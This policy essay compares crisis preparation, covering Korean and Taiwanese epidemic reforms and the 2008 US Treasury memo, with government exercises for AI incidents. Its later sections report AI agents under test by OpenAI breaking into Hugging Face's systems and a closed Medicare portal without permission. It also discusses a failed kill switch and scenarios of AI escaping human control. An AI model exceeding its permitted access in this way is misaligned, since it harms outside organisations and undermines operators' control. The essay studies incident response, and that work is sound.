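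The exercise is more likely to have influenced the agency's decision to add the general coronavirus test, which looks for a piece of genetic code that coronaviruses share and so can detect a new one. Kim and colleagues write that the agency added it in January because of the recent exercise and reports that a new coronavirus might be causing the Wuhan outbreak. The reports alone might have been enough. Researchers had published a test of this kind in 2008, and Taiwan's disease agency had its own test for the new virus by 12 January without taking part in the Korean exercise.

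By the time the first infected traveller reached South Korea, the agency could also have built a specific test from the published genome. The exercise probably helped more in the following days, when regional laboratories were running the general test about a week before they all had the specific one. A reasonable guess is that the exercise saved a week, though it could have saved less, because without the general test the agency might have hurried to distribute the specific one.

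Agency staff wrote both papers after the pandemic had begun, and they had reason to think well of their own exercise. A written request for the test from December 2019 would be stronger evidence, of the kind used in process tracing. Still, the claim is specific, the gap was short and the same people were involved throughout. The decision was technical, and laboratory managers could make it themselves, so it provides little evidence about whether an exercise can change a president's mind.

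### What MERS had already changed

To test 20,000 people a day, South Korea needed private laboratories and commercial kits, which depended on decisions that politicians had made after MERS. A week's head start in public laboratories doesn't explain testing on that scale.

One traveller brought MERS into South Korea in May 2015, and 186 people caught it. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) reports that five patients infected 153 of them, mostly in hospitals. Korean officials concluded that one patient diagnosed late could infect dozens of others. During the outbreak, the country had no quick way to approve new test kits. The government then created an emergency procedure that let hospitals and private laboratories use kits before full approval.

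*Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) reports that the budget for infectious diseases and quarantine then rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016. About half was for research and development, including test kits. The disease agency also gained more power over regional governments and private companies. Parliament gave officials the power to enforce testing and required them to publish patients' movements, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*.

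South Korea first used the emergency procedure in 2016, for MERS and Zika tests. Officials took about 60 days to approve Zika kits and bring in private laboratories. In 2020 the same work took about ten days, because they could reuse the Zika rules and the COVID-19 test relied on similar technology. Zika caused few infections in South Korea, so it served as a rehearsal in which officials had to approve real products. The Zika work probably did more for mass testing than the December 2019 exercise, which focused on identifying the virus.

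An earlier success also suggests that the reforms helped. *The Korean 3T Practice* credits the new surveillance system with helping to contain an imported MERS case in 2018, more than a year before the exercise.

Kim compares South Korea with the United States, which had created its own emergency procedure after the anthrax letters of 2001. Both countries authorised a Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. By 25 February, according to figures Kim quotes from a congressional hearing, the United States had tested 425 cases and South Korea more than 35,000, roughly 500 times as many per head. Kim argues that this was because Americans had designed their procedure to give out drugs and vaccines after an attack, whereas Koreans had designed theirs for mass testing.

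This is plausible, but the American government's own test kits also failed that month, and a sudden large outbreak in the city of Daegu gave South Korea more people to test. Public habits also helped South Korea. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* notes that many Koreans already wore masks against air pollution, and painful memories of MERS probably made them more willing to follow health advice.

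### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan's government also rebuilt its system after a bad SARS outbreak in 2003. It already had a disease-control law and a national agency when the outbreak began, but central and local authorities had overlapping responsibilities, and officials had to seal off a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside.

*Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) reports that an amended law gave the health ministry, and in particular its disease agency, sole responsibility for declaring a public-health emergency. The government also designated hospitals to treat infectious patients and expanded a network that came to include about 1,100 beds in rooms where the air pressure keeps germs from escaping. Airports kept the infrared thermometers they had installed during SARS.

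Taiwan responded quickly to COVID-19. Officials boarded flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December 2019, the day China reported the outbreak. The government opened its central command centre on 20 January 2020, one day before it confirmed its first case. An early forecast had ranked Taiwan second outside mainland China for risk of importing the virus. By the end of November 2020, it had recorded 679 cases and only seven deaths, according to *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*.

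Lin and colleagues give other reasons for Taiwan's speed. Taiwan did not belong to WHO and expected little help from it, and its government distrusted what China said about the outbreak. This distrust could explain the checks of 31 December even without the reforms or the yearly exercises. But it is hard to separate from experience, because it came partly from China's having concealed information about SARS.

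Other parts of the response relied on systems that Taiwan had built for everyday use. The national health insurer covers more than 99% of the population and receives doctors' claims within a day. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) describes how officials linked this database to travel records, so that a doctor could see whether a patient had been to China. In February officials searched the database for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza. They found 113 people to test for Covid-19, one of whom was infected, and contact tracing led to three more cases in his family. The disease agency could use the insurance system in this way within weeks because it already had the authority and the staff.

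### The Treasury's emergency memo

In February 2008, as losses on American mortgages spread through the banks, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out what the government could do if the financial system came close to collapse. Two of his advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a plan called "Break the Glass". In April they and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

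The memo contained four options. The government could buy mortgage-related assets that banks could not sell, guarantee mortgages, refinance individual homeowners' loans, or buy shares in the banks. Paulson preferred the first, at a cost of $500 billion. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the crisis at the Treasury, explain in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that he opposed anything resembling nationalisation. Paulson didn't ask Congress for the money that spring because he expected a refusal and feared that a failed request might start a panic.

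The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Within a week, a three-page draft law was circulating in Washington that would let the Treasury buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* records. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and American share prices fell nearly 9% that day. Congress passed a revised law on 3 October.

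On 14 October the Treasury instead announced that it would invest $250 billion directly in banks, which was close to the memo's fourth option. In November Paulson formally gave up on buying the bad assets.

There were two main reasons for the change. The Treasury couldn't buy the assets quickly, because there were more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage security to price, and advisers expected even small trial auctions to take until December. Buying them would also have added little to the banks' capital, the money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. A bank that sells an asset for exactly its value in the bank's accounts has more cash but no more capital. It gains capital only if the government pays extra:

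capital gained = amount spent × *p* ÷ (1 + *p*),

where *p* is the premium over the value in the accounts. If the government had spent the whole $700 billion at a premium of 10%, the banks would have gained about $64 billion of capital directly. Investing $250 billion in the banks added the full $250 billion. The Treasury estimated that each dollar of capital could support between $8 and $12 of lending, so the investment could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

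This calculation leaves out Paulson's main hope, that a large government buyer would raise the price of all such assets, including those it did not buy. Jester and colleagues thought this was possible but uncertain. They also say they doubted the asset plan in September, but they were writing ten years later, when they knew which plan the government had used and that the investments had made a profit.

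The memo probably helped the Treasury go to Congress sooner, because Paulson and Bernanke had already discussed the main options. The memo is less likely to have been the source of the plan to buy assets. In 2007 the Treasury had encouraged large banks to set up a private fund of at least $75 billion to buy similar assets, and Jester and colleagues say the Treasury returned to this model repeatedly. The switch to buying bank shares did not depend on the memo either. Bernanke and Treasury staff were pressing for it, and Britain announced its own investment in banks on 8 October.

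The plan to buy bad assets was also less ready than it seemed. It was detailed enough to put before Congress, but after six months nobody had designed an auction that could start within weeks.

### When a proposal meets its moment

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of why a plan can wait for months and then reach Congress within days. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to argue that a major change needs a problem that leaders take seriously, a proposal that specialists consider workable, and political conditions that allow leaders to approve it. These usually develop separately, but when they come together, a policy window opens, and advocates can present a proposal they were already promoting as a solution to the current problem.

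A crisis can make a problem urgent and change the politics overnight, but designing a careful proposal takes longer, so proposals that already exist have an advantage. In July 2015, while MERS was still a concern, Korean medical experts called for an emergency approval procedure like the American one. They could copy and adapt the American law, and the Korean government was using its own version 13 months later. A proposal can also remain useful after the people who wrote it have left. According to Swagel (2009), the Obama administration's 2009 programme to prevent foreclosures refined one that the Treasury had developed in October 2007.

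A policy window depends on politics, whereas a decision window depends on how fast the harm is growing. In the spring of 2008, the Treasury may still have had time to prevent much of the damage, but it saw no chance of approval. In September, approval became possible just as the time to prevent a collapse was running out. The Treasury announced the bank investments 29 days after Lehman failed, and even the trial auctions would have taken more than ten weeks.

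South Korea adopted a procedure for emergency test approval too late to help most MERS patients, but the procedure was useful because the government kept it for the next disease. Governments often have their best chance to build standing capabilities just after a crisis, when the public still remembers the harm and leaders are no longer busy with the response.

Kingdon's account is hard to test, because people usually identify a policy window after a proposal has passed. If a proposal fails, they can say that the window was never open. The account is more useful as practical advice. Officials who want a measure adopted in a crisis should have a workable version ready and know who can approve it and what would persuade them.

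### The danger of a ready-made answer

Leaders may also adopt a measure because it is ready, even if it does not suit the crisis. Kingdon built on work by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who argued in 1972 that people in organisations often start with a solution and look for a problem it could solve. A leader with a week to decide can approve a finished plan much more easily than ask for a new one. The people who wrote the plan will usually be confident that it fits, since they have spent months thinking about it.

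The Treasury's asset purchases are a well-documented case of a prepared measure that did not suit the crisis. If the law had allowed only these purchases, the government would have had to return to Congress in the middle of a banking panic. The Treasury chose them partly because a plan was ready, but Paulson already preferred them in the spring, and even without a memo he would have objected just as strongly to government ownership of banks.

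Readiness played a larger part in the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Many members of Congress had little time to read the final text, which included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought before the attacks. Some of these powers may have been useful against terrorism, but Congress adopted them before establishing which failures had allowed the attacks. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004.

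Planners could reduce the risk by preparing more than one option and writing down the conditions in which each would fail. The Treasury memo did include the option that the government eventually used. Planners could also test the difficult part beforehand. A mock auction of a few dozen mortgage securities in the summer of 2008 might have shown how long the real one would take.

Broad legal wording also helps. Treasury staff had wanted the 2008 law to give them wide authority, and the final version let the secretary buy any financial instrument that he and the Federal Reserve chairman considered necessary for stability. This allowed the switch to bank shares within days. But broad wording can let a government go too far. Taiwan's laws allowed "other necessary measures" against the disease, and Lin, Wu and Wu question whether this covered tracking people's phones or publishing the names of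 people in quarantine. They call for more openness and independent oversight, and criticise the lack of a way to appeal.

Congress can also limit a broad power by releasing money in stages or setting an expiry date. In 2008 it initially released half of the $700 billion and required a further step before the Treasury could use the rest. The PATRIOT Act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended that date and in 2006 made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent, so an expiry date guarantees another vote but doesn't ensure that the policy will change.

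### What the successes have in common

| | South Korea, 2020 | Taiwan, 2020 | US Treasury, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful experience | MERS, 2015 | SARS, 2003 | Near-failure of the bank Bear Stearns, March 2008 |
| Agency with authority | Yes | Yes | Only after Congress acted |
| Legal power already in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time from latest preparation to crisis | Two weeks | A year or less | Five months |
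| Other likely causes | Zika, public habits | Distrust of China, insurance database | Older asset-purchase plans, pressure from the Federal Reserve |

All three governments had recent experience of a similar danger, or had kept the memory of it alive through regular exercises. The crisis also came soon after the preparation, as it did in Manchester. The two Asian governments each had an agency with the authority to act and laws already in place. The Treasury had neither, and it had to persuade Congress while banks were failing.

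None of these features guarantees success. The gap between Crimson Contagion and Covid-19 was short too, yet officials had not acted on most of the exercise's findings. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* suggests that countries with more than 100 SARS cases and a fatality rate above 10% also did well against Covid-19, but Canada meets both conditions and was still badly exposed. SARS killed more than 40 people there, and the government created a national public-health agency in 2004. By the end of November 2020, Canada had recorded about 12,000 Covid-19 deaths, roughly a thousand times as many per person as Taiwan. The Canadian reforms may still have helped, since Taiwan is an island and Canada has a long land border with the United States.

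Three cases are also too few to tell which shared features matter. Suppose that half of all governments have any given feature, and that it has no effect. The chance that three successful governments all have it is still one in eight. If researchers compare them on ten such features, and the features are unrelated, the chance of finding at least one that all three share is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

South Korea and Taiwan aren't fully independent cases, since they faced the same virus in the same weeks and both had close ties with China. A fairer study would start with every government that had, say, a recent epidemic and a strong disease agency, and count how many responded well.

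Even in that study, the features would be hard to separate, because they often have the same origin. In South Korea, MERS led to the new law, the larger budget and the stronger agency, and also shaped the scenario for the December 2019 exercise. A country that copied only the exercise might get a useful coronavirus test but have no way to supply it to private laboratories.

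## What governments have rehearsed for AI incidents, and what happened in 2026

South Korea's exercise had a law, an agency and a budget behind it. Exercises about AI are newer, and governments have had less time to build similar support for them. A first real test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers while their developer was testing them.

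### Three cabinets in Europe

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have played ministers in a simulated AI crisis. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 players, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

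In the first of the exercise's two turns, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety limits. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The cabinet could pressure FlowGPT's developer in the first turn, but this was little use in the second, because criminals could switch to the open-weight model, which nobody controlled.

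Players spent a lot of time debating whether there was a crisis at all. Cyberattacks happen every day, and they had no agreed threshold at which more and faster attacks would become a national emergency. They also struggled over what to do about the developer, because acting against it would mean admitting their own failure and harming a company the state had treated as a strategic asset. They couldn't test the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's account of the risks.

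Players also debated how to protect vital systems. Proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks to find weak points. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. They also discussed how to use the money and political attention the crisis brought to make lasting preparations.

The participants wanted six things in place before a real crisis:

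- agreed thresholds for treating an AI incident as a national crisis
- reviews of how exposed vital infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks
- independent experts who can evaluate a model's risks
- specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, instead of broad warnings or silence
- international arrangements that can start quickly
- a regular flow of information from developers, with public funding and contracts as leverage.

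Some of this agreement may come from the design of the exercise. The scenario left the government dependent on the developer's word, so players had an obvious reason to ask for independent evaluators. One of the organisers is also a government evaluator. The demand for thresholds is more convincing, because players could have declared a crisis at any moment and still spent their time debating whether to do so. The players were officials standing in for ministers, so the sessions are better evidence of what advisers would need than of what a cabinet would choose.

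### What American exercises covered

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working out how companies and agencies would share information, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. CISA held a second exercise that September.

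CISA drew on the exercises for a playbook that it had promised by the end of 2024 and published in January 2025. That was quick compared with the follow-up to Cygnus or Alice. The playbook explains what companies should tell CISA about an AI security incident and what CISA will do with the information, but reporting is voluntary. It also deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, while in 2026 AI systems carried out the attacks.

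The US Army's AI exercises have a different purpose. In September 2025 it invited about 15 chief executives to a tabletop exercise that launched a programme to bring AI into the Army more quickly. In April 2026 it brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives, including some from OpenAI, to the Pentagon. They discussed a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, which the Army's press office wrote, says the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to work on and the Army intended to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

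The Army therefore had somebody to act on the findings and a way to buy things, both of which many pandemic exercises lacked. But it was looking for AI tools to adopt, so an official who attended would have had little practice deciding what to do if one of the participating companies lost control of its own system.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, first with an information campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. They also worried that state and local officials would face the crisis first, without clear information from Washington.

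The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, so these games had no direct connection to the White House. They could still influence policy through the report, which recommends preparing playbooks in advance and giving the government a better view of what AI developers are doing.

### The gaps identified in 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, used three hypothetical emergencies to look for gaps in the US government's defences. In one, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research until people can no longer control the system. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users get round a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each scenario, they asked how the government would find out and what it could do.

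In the first scenario, some of the company's employees are worried but do not know whom to tell. Several of the ten recommendations address this. The government would interview developers' staff regularly, run a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators place inspectors at power stations. Wasil and colleagues also wanted a dedicated preparedness unit, written plans with triggers, regular drills, clearer responsibilities for each agency, better protection for model weights and a fast way to warn other countries. They noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks.

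The paper relies on its authors' judgement, and its scenario of runaway research is much more extreme than anything known to have happened in 2026. But the problem in the scenario occurs inside a developer, where only the developer's staff could see it, so the scenario is closer to the real incidents than an exercise about criminals or a foreign army.

The same year, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK needed a proper system for reporting AI incidents to the government. Neither proposal required predicting which incident would come first.

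### The attack on Hugging Face

The systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, were attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI then moved to contain the agents.

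On 26 August OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing, but it was not the first to raise the alarm, and it took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise them as the attackers. Hugging Face could see an attack but could not easily tell whose it was. A government that wanted a full picture in the first week would have needed both companies' evidence.

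The dated record mostly covers what companies and outside researchers did. It does not show which American agency, if any, led the government's response in July, or whether officials used CISA's playbook. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. But Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

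The attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to search what it described as billions of test and training runs for other cases. It found that an agent had entered an Australian government website three weeks before the attack.

### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister's office

As part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into parts of a Services Australia web portal that were closed to the public. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and researchers could use the portal to look up spending statistics.

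In November the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what officials knew. The table combines that account with other reports of the days that followed.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
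| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | Still no officials |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff start checking whether the weakness is real | Some of the agency's technology executives |
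| 15 September | They confirm it, rate the impact as low and take the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a digital intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services | Gallagher |
| 19 September | Gallagher's office alerts colleagues | The prime minister's office, other ministers' offices, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
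| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | Officials get a clear account of what the agent did |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announces the incident | The public |

News of the incident took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI itself did not know about the incident for up to 54 of those days. The company then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and officials took nine more to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI was therefore responsible for about 90% of the delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it was "validating and investigating the facts". This may explain some of the 29 days, since OpenAI was examining a huge number of runs, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email.

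The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had visited California in early September to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and discuss working together. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by then, but it is not clear whether Altman knew. Although the Australian government had access to him, it got the news through a public inbox.

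Services Australia's staff handled the email as a report of a faulty website. This was sensible in one respect, because the fault was real and needed fixing. On 19 September an adviser to Gallagher asked whether they had involved the AI Safety Institute, which Australia had set up earlier in the year. They had not, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, replied that they had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem and looking for other damage. The adviser suggested telling the institute early the following week, partly because people would ask when it had been told.

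The "low" rating also seems correct as a measure of damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the portal held aggregate statistics. But ministers later called the incident the first known case of an AI agent getting into an Australian government system without permission. A severity scale that counts lost data gives little weight to whether an incident is the first of its kind. WHO's pandemic phases had a similar fault in 2009 because they ignored severity.

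Services Australia led the first response, with help from ASD. Information Age describes the steps taken between 10 and 19 September, and activating a national crisis plan was not among them. That was probably reasonable for an incident that did so little harm. But the incident therefore tested whether the warning reached the right people, not whether Australia could manage a serious AI crisis.

### What Australia had prepared

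Australia already had plenty of advice on handling cyber incidents. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that Services Australia's arrangements for handling cybersecurity incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to ten recommendations. ANAO's report also says that 82% of federal agencies had an incident response plan, by their own assessment. But a plan for recovering from a major breach wouldn't necessarily have helped anyone interpret an email from OpenAI.

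In May 2026, a few weeks before the incident, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned all federal agencies more specifically that advanced AI would make old systems and known weaknesses more dangerous, creating what it called a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the government expected AI to cut the time attackers need from days to hours, and told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics. In June, Australia and its closest intelligence partners gave similar advice, including to replace outdated systems and test response plans, Cyber Daily reported.

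The advice described the problem well, because the Medicare portal was an outdated system. Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected website only after the agent had got in. A large agency can't replace its old systems in a few weeks, so the advisory came too late to test whether Services Australia would have followed it. The 2024 audit gave the agency more time, but the public summaries do not show whether its recommendations covered this portal.

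Nobody had settled how a developer should report an incident, either. When parliament was considering new cybersecurity laws in 2024, the charity Good Ancestors asked it to mention "AI crises" alongside floods, bushfires and terrorist attacks in the official explanation of the law. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, the charity's submission, also called for an AI safety institute and a national risk assessment that covered AI. Australia created the institute, but in September 2026 its head, Kate Conroy, heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email, because the normal route for such reports did not include the institute.

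A phone number and an instruction to call the institute would have cost almost nothing and saved about a week after OpenAI sent its email. Only an obligation on OpenAI, or better detection by Services Australia, could have shortened the 83 days before that email. Albanese asked an inquiry to find out why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the access themselves, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

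### Australia's response

Albanese set up a taskforce when he announced the incident. The prime minister's department ran a "rapid review" with the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute and others. According to the title of the department's *Terms of Reference*, the review was about the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. On 10 November, 47 days after the announcement, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

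Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the most important measures for the Australian government to consider. The first is requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases in which a system behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The second is protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The third is a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing it.

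The last two proposals could work against each other. A company may hesitate to report an incident that could lead to a prosecution, just as a country may hide an outbreak for fear of travel bans. Protecting companies that report promptly could solve this problem if they know in advance exactly what is protected. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues for criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI developer, told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, but they may be less willing to support the new crime.

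The government also promised a law in 2027 and an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments of models. Britain's pandemic board had lacked staff, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a similar concern when it asked where people with the skills to assess models would come from.

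Much of this predated the incident, although the taskforce was improvised. A Senate committee had called for a dedicated AI law in 2024, as TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* describes. In December 2025 the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead. But in July 2026, before it knew about the portal, it created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards. So the incident probably did not put AI rules on the agenda. It more convincingly explains the specific duty to report, which addresses exactly what went wrong in September.

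The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the recommendations cover everything the reviewers found. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

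### What Washington did

On 16 October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, CISA and two other federal bodies published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they cover preparing for, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting incidents. Under the practices, a company should expect its agents to find weaknesses in its controls. After an incident, it should restart only once it has checked that the improved controls would have caught the problem. It should also tell the affected organisations and write an after-action report.

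The guidance defines a "control incident" as agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's limits. Unlike a conventional cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident starts with the AI system, though the target may still be another organisation's computers. Under this definition, the Medicare incident would have counted as more than a minor leak of statistics. The agencies also defined near misses, which can provide lessons without anybody suffering harm.

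The agencies could work quickly because they built the practices on existing federal cybersecurity guidance. But the practices are voluntary and leave most of the work to companies. The government now has a document and a place to send reports, which is less than the hotline, resident auditors and drills that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

President Trump also preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it, according to the Associated Press. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* calls it a promise to "self-police". Seven AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023.

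Four days before the accord, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Wasil and colleagues had recommended something similar two years earlier, but the negotiators could have got the idea elsewhere, since the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis is an obvious model. A channel is also useful only if the government using it knows what has happened, and in the Australian case the government would have had nothing to pass on for 83 days.

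Some US states had passed reporting laws before the incidents. California's 2025 law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Most of the incident categories in California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so it probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare incident. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

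The companies are also preparing for a worse incident. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They expect a public revolt and want to influence the laws Congress would then pass. OpenAI said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

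Prepared proposals have an advantage when a policy window opens, so these exercises may affect government decisions more than the official ones do. Congress may also need the companies' knowledge. But if lawmakers have no other worked-out options, they will choose among measures that suit the firms they want to control.

### How far AI resembles a pandemic

Much of the pandemic evidence still applies, because AI incidents also cross borders and early reports of them are unclear. A government may depend on someone with reasons to withhold bad news, as Taiwan did with China in 2003. Testing matters in both cases. A country that cannot evaluate a model has to rely on its developer, much as Britain in February 2020 had to guess how far the virus had spread.

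The developer's control over the evidence is a larger obstacle than anything most governments faced with Covid-19. Once China published the virus's genome, any competent laboratory could build a test, but nobody outside OpenAI could have reviewed its billions of agent runs to find the Medicare incident. Outsiders can detect an attack on their own systems, as Hugging Face did, but those with weaker monitoring may miss it.

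However, a company can stop its own AI system, whereas no health minister could have paused the coronavirus for two weeks. The pause at OpenAI was also reversible and affected far fewer people than a school closure would, so more false alarms are acceptable with such measures. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the company has to be willing and able to act. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup whose "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

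Nobody can recall an open-weight model in this way, because the developer can withdraw its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded. The second turn of the RAND Europe exercise was about this problem, and open-weight models are already in use. Ya Libnan describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, in a campaign against South Korean financial organisations that stole the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. A government facing this kind of misuse has no single company to call, so it has to protect the possible victims.

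Unlike an epidemic, an AI incident can be over before anybody has a decision to make. The agent got into the Medicare portal early one morning, and after that officials could only try to prevent another intrusion. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found weakness and now take about ten hours. His figures may apply only to some weaknesses, but Services Australia took more than 35 hours to see OpenAI's email, and it took the portal offline four days after seeing it.

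AI also changes between exercises. Influenza in 2019 behaved much as it had in 2016, so the lessons of Cygnus had not gone out of date when Covid-19 arrived. CISA's experts rehearsed an AI security incident in June 2024, and two years later AI agents were attacking outsiders during tests run by their developer. If CISA had followed the three-year cycle that the British inquiry recommends for pandemics, its next exercise would have been in June 2027.

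## Designing preparation for a major AI incident

AI systems change too fast for anyone to rehearse every incident they could cause. The decisions leaders would face, such as whether to disconnect a system that hospitals depend on, change more slowly. A government team can start with one such decision and work out what whoever has to decide would need in order to do so within hours.

### One decision on one page

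Suppose a country's hospitals use AI agents from a fictional company, Larkfield, to book operating theatres and order medicines. A team preparing for an incident with these agents could choose one decision and write down everything it depends on, because preparing for AI incidents across all of health care is a task nobody can finish.

| What to settle | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to disconnect Larkfield's agents from every hospital |
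| Holder | The health minister |
| Deputy | The interior minister, if the health minister does not answer within 15 minutes |
| Legal power | An emergency order that lasts 72 hours |
| Evidence | Hospital network logs, the national cyber agency, Larkfield's duty engineer |
| Trigger | Two hospitals find agents changing their own access rights within six hours of each other, or Larkfield reports losing control of an agent |
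| Prepared option | Cancel the agents' passwords everywhere and switch to paper lists, with extra clerks on call |
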